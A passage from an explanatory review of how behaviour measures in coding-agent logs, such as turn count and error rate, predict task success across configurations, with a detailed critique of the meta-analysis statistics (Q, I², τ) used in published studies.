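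These numbers are all correct, but they suit different purposes. Length helps us guess which of the strong agent's runs failed because it reflects task difficulty, but that doesn't mean the agent should stop sooner. A limit of 50 turns would cut off all of the strong agent's runs on the hard task, including the five successes. It would also be a mistake to make the weak agent take more turns because successful runs on the same task are longer. Mehtiyev and Assunção found the same kind of reversal for trajectory length in their real data.

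### False hits from screening many measures

Researchers can extract dozens of measures from a log at little cost, and some will appear to predict success by chance. At the 5% level, a useless measure has a 95% chance of correctly showing nothing. If we test 20 independent useless measures, the chance of at least one false hit is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

Behaviour measures are rarely independent of one another. The chance of at least one false positive is usually lower than it would be with independent measures, but false positives tend to occur together. Several related measures may therefore all appear to predict success because of the same chance pattern in the data, and be mistaken for separate confirmations.

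Mehtiyev and Assunção screened 90 features of tasks, rather than of agent behaviour, by comparing the 12 short-fix tasks that no agent solved with 25 that every agent solved. Five features reached the 5% level, and chance alone would produce four or five. But three of them had p-values of 0.003 or lower, and chance would produce only about 0.3 such results in 90 tests, so these three probably reflect a real difference. All three concern how many tests or test files a task involves, so they amount to roughly one finding. The other two could easily be due to chance.

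Open-ended searches for patterns involve many more possibilities. Eight action labels allow 4,096 sequences of four actions, and Bouzenia and Pradel had only about ten successful runs per agent, so their patterns are best treated as hypotheses to test on other runs.

The Cramér's V example above also involves selection, because Blackbox AI and MarsCode have the largest effects among the eight agents. If errors had no real association with success in any of eight independent agents, at least two would fall outside the 5% limits about 6% of the time. The opposite signs therefore suggest that the direction differs between agents, but two agents selected this way are not enough to establish it.

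A simple correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests, so each of 20 measures has to be significant at the 0.25% level. This works only if researchers count everything they tried, including abandoned thresholds and alternative comparisons. Majgaonkar and colleagues' test of length was less affected by this problem because they stated their hypothesis first, but that does not control for task difficulty.

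Ma and colleagues mostly avoid p-values, because with 64,380 runs even a trivial association would be statistically significant. They instead report effect sizes for all 20 of their signals (the seven rules and 13 numerical measures), including those that predicted nothing.

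## How agreement across configurations is tested

An effect size describes one configuration. To test whether a measure predicts success in the same direction across configurations, we need effect sizes from many of them and a way to tell real disagreement from noise. Ma and colleagues took their method from meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of separate studies. In medicine, those studies might be trials of similar treatments. Here, each configuration counts as a study and its runs as the patients.

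Of the 64,380 runs, 16,522 come from 33 models on mini-swe-agent and 47,858 come from 93 configurations on the other 42 frameworks. The 13 numerical measures each have a rank-biserial correlation r for 119 of the 126 configurations. The seven yes/no rules each have a Cramér's V for between 40 and 111 configurations.

All 119 configurations attempted the same 500 tasks, whereas the trials in a medical meta-analysis usually enrol different patients. A peculiarity of those tasks could push many of the effects the same way, so the configurations provide less independent evidence than 119 separate studies would. The collection also reflects what people chose to submit or run, and about a quarter of the configurations use mini-swe-agent. A different mix could well change the 47 to 48 split on error rate.

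### The weighted mean

The first step is to average the effects, giving more weight to the more precise ones:

r̄ = Σ wₘrₘ / Σ wₘ, with wₘ = 1/σₘ².

Here rₘ is the effect in configuration m and σₘ is its standard error, the typical size of the sampling noise in rₘ. For the rules, V replaces r. When a measure has no real association with success and no two runs tie, the standard error of r is

σ = 2√((n₁ + n₂ + 1)/(12n₁n₂)),

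where n₁ and n₂ are again the numbers of resolved and failed runs. A configuration that resolves 250 of 500 tasks has a standard error of about 0.052, and one that resolves only 50 has about 0.086. The first therefore gets 2.8 times the weight of the second.

Ma and colleagues describe their model as random-effects, which allows the true effect to differ between configurations, but the weights they print belong to a fixed-effect model. *Undue reliance on I2 in assessing heterogeneity may mislead* (Rücker, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2008) gives the random-effects weight as 1/(σₘ² + τ²), where τ is the standard deviation of the true effects. If the true effects vary a lot, this formula makes the weights much more equal. For turn count, the ratio of 2.8 would fall to about 1.2. If the published means follow the printed formula, they give more weight to configurations that resolve around half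 of their tasks. Q and I², which measure disagreement, normally use the fixed-effect weights anyway.

A mean can also hide disagreement between configurations. It is zero both when a measure predicts nothing in any configuration and when the effect is +0.3 in half of them and −0.3 in the other half.

### Cochran's Q, I² and the direction split

Cochran's Q adds up the squared distances of the effects from the weighted mean, using the same weights:

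Q = Σ wₘ(rₘ − r̄)².

If every configuration had the same true effect, sampling noise alone would make Q about K − 1, where K is the number of configurations. I² turns the excess into a percentage:

I² = max(0, 1 − (K − 1)/Q) × 100%.

An I² of 0% means the effects differ no more than noise alone would produce. At 75%, noise accounts for about a quarter of the variation.

The direction split ⟨n₊, n₋⟩ counts the configurations with a positive effect and those with a negative one. It shows whether the effects lie on both sides of zero, which Q does not, because Q squares the distances. Three invented sets of four configurations illustrate this. Every effect has a standard error of 0.05, so every weight is 1/0.05² = 400.

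| Effects | Weighted mean | Q | I² | Direction split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.20, +0.10, −0.10, −0.20 | 0 | 40 | 92.5% | 2/2 |
| +0.50, +0.40, +0.20, +0.10 | +0.30 | 40 | 92.5% | 4/0 |
| +0.02, −0.02, +0.03, −0.03 | 0 | 1.04 | 0% | 2/2 |

In the first set, the squared distances from the mean add up to 0.10, so Q = 400 × 0.10 = 40 and I² = 1 − 3/40 = 92.5%. The second set has the same distances around a mean of +0.30, so its Q and I² are the same. A developer could use the measure in all four configurations in the second set, although a numerical threshold from one might not suit another. In the first set, a rule that helps pick out successes in two configurations would pick out failures in the other two.

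The signs in the third set split as evenly as those in the first, but each effect is smaller than its standard error, so new runs could easily reverse any of the signs. An even split is therefore evidence of disagreement only if Q or I² also shows more variation than noise would produce.

The conclusions we can draw from a roughly even split depend on how precise the estimates are, even though the count itself doesn't use their standard errors. Ma and colleagues therefore overstate the evidence when they call such a split direct evidence that a measure plays opposite roles in different configurations, and argue that this conclusion does not depend on precision.

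### Effects too small to count

The two sides of a split often add up to less than the number of configurations because Ma and colleagues left "near-zero" effects out of both counts. For error rate, the counts are 47 and 48, which leaves out 24 of the 119 configurations. The paper gives no numerical cutoff for "near-zero", and the notes under its tables call the same configurations "zero-effect".

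Exact zeros are unlikely to explain all 24. With 250 resolved and 250 failed runs, there are 62,500 pairs, and an exact zero requires resolved runs to score higher in exactly as many pairs as failed runs do. This can happen in a framework that never records an error, because all its runs tie, but it should be rare elsewhere. If the effects follow a bell curve with the published mean and I², the numbers of missing configurations for error rate, exploration ratio and modification ratio all imply a cutoff between 0.02 and 0.03.

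The cutoff of 0.02 is smaller than the standard error of a typical effect, 0.052, so the counts include many configurations where the sign of the effect is uncertain. If error rate had no real association with success in any of the 119 configurations, noise alone would put about 42 of them above 0.02 and about 42 below −0.02, close to the published counts of 47 and 48.

The estimated effect of error rate differs across configurations by more than noise would explain. The published I² of 69.4% implies a Cochran's Q of 118/(1 − 0.694), or about 386. If all the configurations had the same true effect, Q would average 118, with a standard deviation of about 15. Q is also far above what noise would produce for the other 19 measures and rules.

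### Results for the 20 measures and rules

Seven of the numerical measures were defined earlier. The other six are:

- **Modification ratio:** the share of actions that change files
- **Repetition rate:** the share of actions that repeat an earlier action in the run word for word
- **Motif entropy:** the variety of pairs of consecutive states, which Ma and colleagues call motifs
- **Transition entropy:** the variety of moves from one pair to the next, and so of three-turn sequences
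- **Self-loop rate:** the share of those moves in which all three turns have the same state
- **Post-error motif ratio:** the share of pairs in which at least one of the two turns comes straight after an error

In the first table, a positive mean r again means that successful runs have lower values. "Agreement" is the larger side of the split as a share of both sides combined, calculated from the published counts. The last column gives the class Ma and colleagues assign to each measure's direction.

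| Measure | Mean r | Lower / higher values go with success | Agreement | I² | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revisit rate | +0.263 | 113 / 3 | 97% | 90.3% | stable |
| Turn count | +0.320 | 111 / 4 | 97% | 91.4% | stable |
| Backtrack rate | +0.154 | 102 / 8 | 93% | 88.9% | stable |
| Transition entropy | +0.218 | 106 / 9 | 92% | 91.5% | stable |
| Motif entropy | +0.161 | 100 / 13 | 88% | 91.7% | stable |
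| Cascade rate | +0.046 | 76 / 13 | 85% | 45.0% | none |
| Repetition rate | +0.066 | 86 / 15 | 85% | 81.4% | none |
| Self-loop rate | +0.111 | 95 / 18 | 84% | 85.9% | unstable |
| Test ratio | −0.036 | 29 / 55 | 65% | 75.7% | unstable |
| Post-error motif ratio | −0.016 | 37 / 63 | 63% | 72.9% | unstable |
| Modification ratio | +0.026 | 60 / 42 | 59% | 88.7% | unstable |
| Exploration ratio | +0.018 | 61 / 44 | 58% | 89.4% | unstable |
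| Error rate | +0.006 | 47 / 48 | 51% | 69.4% | unstable |

The second table gives the results for the seven rules, with V in place of r.

| Rule | K | Mean V | Positive / negative | Agreement | I² | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P5, short trajectory | 103 | +0.153 | 93 / 8 | 92% | 86.8% | stable |
| P3, short cascades | 108 | +0.055 | 86 / 13 | 87% | 50.8% | none |
| P1, navigate before modify | 40 | +0.026 | 26 / 12 | 68% | 57.3% | none |
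| P2, moderate exploration | 106 | +0.022 | 60 / 34 | 64% | 68.9% | none |
| P7, test after modify | 86 | +0.017 | 50 / 33 | 60% | 75.0% | unstable |
| P4, fast cascade recovery | 111 | +0.001 | 44 / 54 | 55% | 59.4% | unstable |
| P6, low late entropy | 101 | −0.008 | 45 / 46 | 51% | 69.7% | unstable |

I² is a poor guide to whether an effect keeps the same direction across configurations. Revisit rate and turn count have the most consistent directions, but also two of the higher I² values. Their effects differ widely in size but mostly share a sign, as in the second invented set. Cascade rate has the lowest I², but its direction in 13 configurations is the opposite of the majority's. Its average effect is so close to zero that even small differences between configurations can change the sign.

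The average effects are also mostly weak. Only turn count, revisit rate and transition entropy have a mean r above 0.2. For turn count, +0.32 means that in a random pair of one resolved and one failed run from the same configuration, the failed run is longer about 66% of the time (ignoring ties). For cascade rate, the figure is about 52%, so it is almost no help in predicting the outcome of an individual run, even where its direction is right.

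### The stable and unstable classes

Ma and colleagues call a measure's direction stable if at least 88% of configurations agree on it. In their view, only stable measures support general principles that carry over between configurations, such as "shorter runs tend to succeed".

The 88% figure excludes configurations where the effect is near zero. If we divide by all 119 configurations, agreement falls from 88% to 84% for motif entropy and from 93% to 86% for backtrack rate, which puts both below the threshold. Excluding the near-zero configurations is reasonable because an effect near zero doesn't contradict either direction. But a developer who adopts a stable measure may still find that it doesn't predict success in their own configuration.

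The choice of measures for the unstable class is harder to defend. Self-loop rate is in the class with 84% agreement, but cascade rate and repetition rate, with 85%, are classed as neither stable nor unstable. P1 and P2 are also in neither class, although 34 of 94 configurations go against the majority on P2, which puts it much closer to P7 than to any stable measure. Ma and colleagues note that a 90% threshold would move motif entropy into the unstable class. This implies that every measure below the threshold is unstable. If so, the class is missing five of the 20 entries at the 88% threshold.

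The agreement figures suggest a simpler division of the 20 measures, since ten have agreement of 84% or more and the other ten have 68% or less. This puts self-loop rate, cascade rate, repetition rate and P3 among the measures with a mostly consistent direction. The grouping fits the published counts better, but it is based on those same data and would need to be confirmed on new configurations. P1 is the least certain entry in the lower group because only 40 configurations contribute to it.

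The six stable measures also overlap. P5 is turn count with a cutoff, and run length affects the revisit, backtrack and entropy measures too. Ma and colleagues accept that all six are correlated and effectively describe one thing, which they call trajectory complexity. The six are best read as a single finding about long and complicated runs, and a developer who combines them in one score will gain much less than six independent predictors would offer.

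### Why the I² labels depend on the number of runs

Ma and colleagues also classify the measures by I². They call a measure universal if its I² is below 25%, moderate if it is at least 25% but below 75%, and configuration-specific if it is 75% or higher. Ten of the 13 numerical measures and two of the seven rules are configuration-specific, and none of the 20 is universal. P7 is exactly at the 75% boundary. P6 is moderate in the main analysis, but its I² ranges from 54.2% to 80.0% when the researchers vary the thresholds, and it becomes configuration-specific in one of their settings.

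They credit these boundaries to a 2003 paper by Julian Higgins and others. Higgins and López-López (2025), in *Reflections on the I-squared index for measuring inconsistency in meta-analysis*, explain that the 2003 paper tentatively labelled values of 25%, 50% and 75% low, moderate and high, and meant these labels only for randomised trials. They advise against using such benchmarks to categorise results.

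Their main objection is that I² compares the true differences with the sampling noise. Larger studies have less noise, so I² rises with study size even if the true differences stay the same. Rücker and colleagues demonstrated this by simulating increasingly precise versions of the 70 trials in a meta-analysis of clot-dissolving treatment for heart attacks. At 64 times the original precision, I² had risen from 18.6% to 96.0%, while the estimated variance of the true effects fluctuated without a clear trend.

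Large data sets can therefore produce a high I² from small differences. According to Higgins and López-López, the median I² was 22% in a large collection of meta-analyses of trials with yes/no outcomes, but 96.9% in meta-analyses of how common a condition is, which often draw on very large surveys. Agent configurations with about 500 runs each probably fall between the two.

### How much the true effects vary

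Higgins and López-López recommend reporting τ, the standard deviation of the true effects, to describe how much the effects really differ. Ma and colleagues do not report it, but we can estimate it roughly from their figures. *From Five-Number Summary to Absolute Heterogeneity*, a 2026 review of methods for meta-analysis, gives the relationship behind I²:

I² ≈ τ²/(τ² + σ²), and therefore τ ≈ σ√(I²/(1 − I²)).

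With σ = 0.052, the value for 250 resolved and 250 failed runs, the estimated standard deviation of the true effects for error rate is 0.052 × √(0.694/0.306), or about 0.08. If the true effects follow a bell curve, about two thirds of configurations have an r within 0.08 of the mean, which is almost zero. At an r of +0.08, if we pair a failed run with a resolved one, the failed run has the higher error rate in about 54% of pairs and the resolved run in 46%. So the relationship between error rate and success really does differ between configurations, but in most of them error rate barely separates success from failure in either direction.

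The estimate also shows how much the I² labels depend on the number of runs. If the true effects of error rate have a standard deviation of 0.08 and each configuration resolves half its tasks, I² would be about 18% ("universal") on a benchmark with 50 tasks and about 96% ("configuration-specific") on one with 5,000. The same disagreement would be "moderate" on SWE-bench Verified, which gives 500 runs per configuration. With that many runs, a measure can be labelled universal only if the standard deviation of its true effects is below about 0.03. Hardly any measure of behaviour could be expected to meet that standard, and none did.

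For turn count, the same calculation gives a τ of about 0.17 around a mean of +0.32. Zero is almost two standard deviations below the mean, so only about 3% of configurations should have a true effect in the opposite direction. This explains how turn count can have one of the highest I² values but only four reversals.

We can also estimate the share of configurations in which an effect is large enough to matter. Siemens, Borenstein and colleagues (2025) propose this for medical treatments in *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis*. They choose a threshold for a useful or harmful effect, then use the mean and τ to estimate the share of comparable studies beyond it. In one example, they estimate that exercise programmes for people with heart failure would improve quality of life by a worthwhile amount in about 65% of settings and reduce it by a comparable amount in about 3%.

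The method gives these rough estimates when applied to agents with a threshold of 0.1, at which one type of run has the higher value in 55% of pairs. The estimates are calculated from the published means and I² values, and Ma and colleagues do not report them.

| Measure | Estimated τ | Lower values clearly go with success (r > +0.1) | Higher values clearly go with success (r < −0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
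| Turn count | 0.17 | 90% | 1% |
| Self-loop rate | 0.13 | 53% | 5% |
| Exploration ratio | 0.15 | 29% | 22% |
| Modification ratio | 0.14 | 30% | 19% |
| Test ratio | 0.09 | 7% | 24% |
| Error rate | 0.08 | 11% | 9% |
| Cascade rate | 0.05 | 12% | under 1% |

Exploration ratio looks like a more serious case of disagreement than error rate, which Ma and colleagues present as their clearest case and which has the most even split among the numerical measures. About half of configurations should have an exploration-ratio effect beyond the threshold, divided fairly evenly between the two directions, compared with about a fifth for error rate. A developer who copied a rule about how much the agent should explore would therefore be more likely to do noticeable harm than one who copied a rule about errors. The estimates also support moving self-loop rate out of the unstable class, since a clear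 effect in the minority direction should be uncommon.

These figures depend on the standard error, which varies between configurations. It is larger for configurations that resolve very few or nearly all of their tasks, which would raise τ, while ties between runs make it smaller. If the typical standard error were 0.07 instead of 0.052, τ for error rate would be just over 0.10. The effects would still be modest, but about a third of configurations would pass the threshold.

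The bell curve is a rough assumption too. It predicts about three negative effects for turn count, close to the published count of four, but about 28 for repetition rate, where the published count is only 15. It can also miss extreme cases. For P5, the rule that favours short runs, one configuration has a V of −0.36, far below what a bell curve centred on +0.15 would predict. Unless that configuration has very few runs, its longer runs really do succeed more often, and P5 would mislead a developer with such an agent, even though it is one of the most consistent rules in the data.

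## Error rate

Early evidence appeared to confirm the intuition that an agent whose commands keep failing is less likely to solve its task. Chen and colleagues report in their abstract that Python errors during a run correlate with lower resolve rates. Majgaonkar and colleagues repeat the finding as the abstract states it when they review earlier work.

The evidence for the finding is less clear. Having at least one error made no difference to the overall resolve rate. Five of the eight agents resolved fewer tasks in runs with an error, and three resolved more. The resolve rate stayed between 52% and 59% in runs with up to ten errors, then fell to 37% with 11 to 15 errors, 28% with 16 to 20, and 23% with more than 20.

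Run length may explain that fall better than the errors do. Longer runs leave more chances for errors, and the correlation between errors and steps was 0.59 overall and 0.94 for MarsCode. Failed runs are also longer than successful ones in almost every configuration. Runs with a dozen errors would therefore fail more often even if the errors did no harm. Ma and colleagues use error rate instead of a count, which should remove much of this effect.

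When errors are measured as the share of turns with an error, however, the direction of the effect is no longer consistent. The configurations split 47 to 48, and most of their effects are small (+0.006 on average). The two studies also count different errors, since Chen and colleagues include only Python errors. The two sets of results are compatible. A very large number of errors is a bad sign, perhaps because such runs are long, but the share of turns with an error is nearly useless as a general predictor.

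Error rate is no better for ranking agents in the data from Chen and colleagues. Of the eight agents, W&B Programmer had the smallest share of runs with an error (21%) and the highest resolve rate, but CodeShell had the second smallest share (31%) and the lowest resolve rate.

### Different events in one count

One reason for the disagreement may be that an error count includes both mistakes and errors the agent triggers deliberately. According to *Trajectory shapes*, an April 2026 blog post from the software consultancy nilenso, SWE-agent is prompted by default to write a script that reproduces the bug and run it to confirm the error. If the bug is a crash, a script that reproduces it ends in a traceback, so the log contains an error before the agent starts the repair. If the bug is a wrong value, the same step may produce no error message.

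The absence of an error can be a bad sign. *RepoLaunch* (2026) classifies the failures of coding agents on tasks in several programming languages and on Windows. One category is reproduction scripts that run without error but do not reproduce the issue.

A failing test after an edit is usually useful too, because it shows the agent that the bug is still there or the edit broke something else. Both errors in the invented eight-turn run were of this kind, and the agent used them to reach a working fix.

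A syntax error from a bad edit reveals little about the original bug. Such errors were the problem in GPT-4's failed run on django-15863, which had 28 of them. The successful run was one action longer and had none, so error count could distinguish the two runs but run length could not. The kind of error also affects how to interpret the count, because 28 failing tests after serious attempts at a fix would have looked much more promising.

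The framework also affects when a syntax error appears. Chen and colleagues note that SWE-agent has a linter, a program that checks each edit and blocks those with faulty syntax, and they cite a 3% improvement in resolve rate from it. A framework without a linter might accept the same broken edit and record no error until the agent ran the file, so a linter can add errors to the agent's log even though it helps the agent.

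Newer models seem to get stuck on bad edits less often. *RepoLaunch* compares its results with the original SWE-agent paper, in which loops of edits and errors made up 23.4% of GPT-4's failures. For the newer models it evaluated, the figure was below 4%. The benchmarks differ, so the comparison is rough, but an error rate calibrated on GPT-4 probably measured a different mixture of events than it would with newer models.

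Some types of Python error are more strongly associated with failure than others. Chen and colleagues calculated failure rates for 17 types of error that agents struggled to fix. Runs with a `KeyError` failed 67% of the time (16 of 24) and runs with an `ImportError` 42% of the time (23 of 55), compared with about 45% for all runs. Many of the groups are small, and some errors occur mainly on particular tasks. For example, Django's database integrity errors recurred in only seven tasks, so their 70% failure rate may reflect the difficulty of those tasks.

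### GPT-5 and the missing editing tool

Some errors arise because a model and a framework fit together badly. The nilenso post compares Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 in SWE-agent on the same 730 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. About 20% of GPT-5's steps failed, partly because it kept calling `apply_patch`, the main editing tool in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. SWE-agent does not provide that tool, so the calls returned "command not found".

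In nilenso's *Reference Tables*, problems with shell commands and patches account for 63.1% of GPT-5's failed steps. This group includes the missing tool, which accounts for 968 failed steps, or 11.2% of all failures. Many of the commands in this group ended in a stray closing brace left over from GPT-5's tool-call format. Another 13.3% of failures were requests for lines that did not exist, such as lines 1 to 200 of a 92-line file.

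The counts also give the share of all steps that failed in each way:

| Kind of failure | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| The tool call itself failed | 2.0% | 18.3% |
| Code run by the agent crashed | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| Tests failed | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| All failures | 4.8% | 19.9% |

In SWE-agent, GPT-5's error rate is about four times Claude Sonnet 4.5's, and nearly all of the gap comes from failed tool calls. Code crashed at almost the same rate for both models, and tests failed more often for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which also ran far more of them. GPT-5's error rate therefore mostly measures how well its tool calls suit SWE-agent, and it could be much lower in Codex, where `apply_patch` exists.

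Claude Sonnet 4.5 resolved 43.7% of the tasks and GPT-5 36.3%, but this does not show that the failed calls caused any of GPT-5's failures. GPT-5 worked around many of these calls, and nilenso states that their effect on the outcome is unknown. If the failed calls are about equally common in GPT-5's successful and failed runs, they mainly add noise to the error rate, which would hide any information in the much rarer crashes and failing tests.

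Counting each kind of error separately would avoid this problem, but no comparison as large as Ma and colleagues' has tested whether such counts predict success in the same direction across configurations.

### Mistakes without error messages

Error counts also miss mistakes that produce no error message. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines 1,184 failed runs on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, covering three frameworks and seven models. Annotators marked three steps in each run: the mistake that decided the outcome, the point after which the agent never recovered, and the first visible sign of trouble.

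Half of the failed runs had made the decisive mistake by step 7 and were past recovery by about step 12, but it took until about step 16 for half of them to show a visible sign of trouble. Two annotators labelled every failed run and agreed well, but they knew how each run had ended, which makes the exact steps less certain. If the pattern is right, many failing runs show no sign of trouble in their logs when a warning would be most useful.

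### The order of errors

Several measures use the order of errors as well as their number. One of these is cascade rate. Lower cascade rates go with success in 76 configurations and higher rates in 13, which is a much more consistent direction than error rate shows. This suggests that whether errors cluster together matters more than how often they occur, perhaps because an agent that hits one error after another is often stuck. But the average effect is very small.

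Post-error activity shows the opposite tendency. Higher values of the post-error motif ratio, described in the previous section, went with success in 63 configurations, and lower values did in 37. Ma and colleagues interpret the 63 as cases where "persistent repair pays off". The ratio cannot establish this because it does not record what the agent did after an error. An agent that studies the error message can get the same value as one that repeats the same command.

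The ratio also depends on how errors are spaced. In the eight-turn run, the tests fail in turns 4 and 6, and four of the seven pairs include a turn straight after an error. If the tests failed in turns 4 and 5 instead, only three pairs would include one, and the ratio would fall from 0.57 to 0.43, although the error rate would still be 0.25. The tendency towards higher values may therefore partly repeat the cascade-rate result that errors are less bunched in successful runs.

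Fast recovery (rule P4) was associated with success in 44 configurations and with failure in 54. The rule applies only to the first cascade, which may just be the agent reproducing the bug.

In the February 2026 blog post *What 48,000 AI Agent Trajectories Reveal*, Thakur tested whether errors become more or less common during a run. The post reports Cohen's d, which here is the difference between the averages for successful and failed runs, divided by their standard deviation. For the total number of errors, d was −0.14, which Thakur describes as basically noise. For the error trend, d was 0.43 after controlling for run length. If the values follow bell curves, the trend would correctly distinguish a successful run from a failed one in about 62% of pairs, compared with 54% for the total.

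This result is stronger than those for any of the error measures in Ma and colleagues' data, but the evidence is narrower than the title suggests. The 0.43 comes only from a subset of 2,904 SWE-agent runs, which used older models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It also pools these models, so if errors tend to build up in the runs of weaker models, which fail more often anyway, the pooled effect could be larger than the effect within any one configuration.

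Thakur acknowledges that the effect varies between configurations and compares seven of them in a chart. The post describes the error trend as "inconsistent or near-zero" in those that use OpenHands, but its text does not give a value for each configuration, so the size of the variation is unclear. Even for vocabulary richness (the share of different words in the agent's reasoning), which was the most consistent signal, d ranged from 0.22 to 0.75. The error trend is inconsistent in direction, so there is even less reason to treat it as a general rule.

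The trend also appears late in a run, which limits its usefulness. Error rates in successful and failed runs were similar until the final third, when they fell sharply in the successful ones. A monitor cannot detect when the final third has begun, and by then most of the money has been spent. Part of the fall may also be a result of success, since fixing a bug stops the errors that the bug caused.

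### Persistence or collapse

Ma and colleagues propose that the 47 to 48 split reflects differences in workflow. They argue that in long, deliberate workflows, few errors mean the agent has found the right code, while many mean it is failing. In workflows that alternate quickly between editing and testing, they take many errors as a sign that the agent is persisting with a repair.

The idea is plausible, but Mehtiyev and Assunção proposed it after seeing the split, and it is easy to label a run "persistence" or "collapse" once the outcome is known. They compare two 32-step runs on a task called astropy-13579. CodeSweep with Kimi K2 explored the code, went through a loop of patches and failures, and eventually passed a test. SWE-agent with GPT-4 edited the code in its first step and entered a loop of patches and runtime errors that it never got out of. Partway through, someone reading either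 log would have seen an agent making edits and getting errors.

A fair test would classify the workflows first, then check whether error rate predicts success in some and failure in others. Ma and colleagues sorted their configurations into five groups by the shape of their runs, but they do not report the direction of error rate's effect for each group. They did test whether the framework helps explain differences in this effect, and the actual framework labels did no better than randomly assigned ones. For post-error activity and fast recovery, model family did better than chance and framework did not. These results weaken an explanation based on frameworks but do not rule it out, because many frameworks appear with only one model family.

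Ma and colleagues accept that task difficulty could also produce the split. Suppose one agent gives up quickly on hard tasks and another keeps trying until it reaches its limit. The first agent's failed runs would contain few errors and the second agent's would contain many, even if errors had no effect on either agent's chance of success.

Ma and colleagues report only one intervention, and it is very small. They ran SWE-agent on 14 tasks, using the same model with and without a rule that sent the agent back to searching for the faulty code after an error. The agent resolved two tasks without the rule and three with it, a difference that could easily come from ordinary variation between runs. If the true resolve rates were 2/14 and 3/14, a comparison of two separate groups would need about 450 tasks in each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level. Using the same tasks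 in both conditions would reduce that number, but 14 is still far too few, as they acknowledge.

Testing the main claim would require a trial in at least two frameworks with clearly different workflows, ideally with the same model in both, rather than a larger trial in SWE-agent alone. If errors are a sign of collapse in one workflow and of persistence in another, sending the agent back to search should help in the first and help less, or do harm, in the second.

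## Turn count

Unlike error rate, turn count predicts success in the same direction across nearly all agent configurations. An agent's failed runs are usually longer than its successful ones. *SWE-agent* (2024), the paper that introduced the framework of that name, reported this pattern early. With GPT-4 Turbo, resolved runs ended sooner and came near the $4 budget less often.

Majgaonkar and colleagues measured the gap for three agents on two versions of SWE-bench. They count the agent's reasoning, its action and the result as separate steps, so a turn can contain up to three steps.

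| Agent | Benchmark version | Mean steps, successful | Mean steps, failed | Longest successful run | Longest failed run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | Lite | 61.0 | 79.9 | 297 | 296 |
| OpenHands | Verified | 54.1 | 98.6 | 295 | 297 |
| SWE-agent | Lite | 158.4 | 178.3 | 537 | 351 |
| SWE-agent | Verified | 152.0 | 180.1 | 447 | 377 |
| Prometheus | Lite | 87.2 | 136.5 | 192 | 691 |
| Prometheus | Verified | 146.6 | 220.9 | 546 | 715 |

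Failed runs were between 12.6% and 82.5% longer on average than successful ones, and their lengths varied more. But SWE-agent's longest run on each version succeeded, so a limit just above its longest failed run would have cut off runs that went on to solve their tasks.

Mehtiyev and Assunção found that failed runs were longer than successful ones in all 19 agents they studied. The gap ranged from 14.0% for OpenHands with GPT-5 to 111.9% for SWE-agent with a 32-billion-parameter model. In Ma and colleagues' much larger collection, shorter runs were associated with success in 111 configurations and longer runs in four.

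Percentage differences in average length can make length look more informative than it is. Failed runs were 89% longer on average than successful ones for Kimi K2 in the CodeSweep framework, but only 20% longer for Claude 3 Opus in SWE-agent. Yet a randomly chosen failed run is longer than a randomly chosen successful one about 69% of the time for the CodeSweep agent and 75% for the SWE-agent one, ignoring ties. A few very long failed runs probably raise CodeSweep's average. Across all 19 agents, this share ranges from 59% to 78%, so failed runs do tend to be longer, but length is a weak guide to whether a single run failed.

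The pattern is also weaker in agents that never check their work. Bouzenia and Pradel found that AutoCodeRover's successful and failed runs had similar average lengths, about six iterations overall. The version they studied stops after applying a patch and does not run tests, so no test failure can lead it to try again.

A result about turns also may not apply when length is measured in tokens. In the same study, failed OpenHands runs had more iterations than successful ones, but successful runs consumed more input tokens. There were only about ten successful runs, so this difference may be due to chance.

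### The reversal on shared tasks

All these results compare an agent's runs on different tasks. Mehtiyev and Assunção also compared different agents on the same task, using the 416 tasks that some agents resolved and others did not. Successful runs on these tasks averaged 44.0 steps, against 39.6 for failed runs, and were longer on 263 of the tasks (63%). This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁹).

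Both results can be true for the same reasons as in the earlier example of a strong and a weak agent. An agent fails more often on hard tasks, and most successes on any one task come from stronger agents. All 19 agents tended to take more steps on tasks that fewer agents solved, though the rank correlation between a task's resolve rate and run length ranged widely, from −0.13 to −0.57.

Stronger agents may also take more turns. On mini-swe-agent, Ma and colleagues found that weak models stopped after short runs, while strong models often continued past 40 turns.

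Difficulty clearly contributes to length, but the comparison within tasks does not show whether a particular agent would do better or worse by working longer. Later work sometimes overinterprets the reversal. For example, *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* cites it as establishing that length reflects difficulty rather than the quality of the agent's strategy.

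Stronger agents don't always take more turns, either. *SWE-CI* (2026) tested 20 models on long-term maintenance of codebases, with at most 20 turns per task. The weaker models tended to use all 20 without meeting the requirements, while stronger models finished early. A turn in *SWE-CI* seems to be a whole round of work rather than a single command, so the counts aren't comparable with those above, but the trend is the opposite.

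Turn count is therefore a poor way to rank agents, whether longer or shorter runs are taken as better. Among the five groups of configurations in Ma and colleagues' data, the group with the longest runs (median 44 turns) and the group with the shortest (median 10) both resolved 42.1% of their tasks. The most successful group (median 37) resolved 57.6%.

Runs on individual tasks can differ even more in length without differing in success. Badertdinov and Golubev picked out three tasks that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, using the same framework, both solved in all five attempts.

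| Task | Claude Opus 5, mean actions | GPT-5.6 Sol, mean actions |
|---|---|---|
| pypsa-1653 | 62.4 | 15.0 |
| ytmusicapi-909 | 67.2 | 11.6 |
| lsdb-1349 | 69.8 | 20.2 |

On the second task, Claude Opus 5 made many narrow searches, while GPT-5.6 Sol read up to 800 lines of a file with one command. On the third, Claude Opus 5 ran more tests and kept checking after its last edit. The researchers chose these tasks as illustrations, so the size of the gap may not be typical. The examples still show that a run four times as long is not necessarily worse.

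### Runs that end at the limit

Frameworks' limits on run length may explain part of the association between length and failure. A run that reaches its limit has the maximum length, and it has usually failed because the agent hasn't submitted a working patch.

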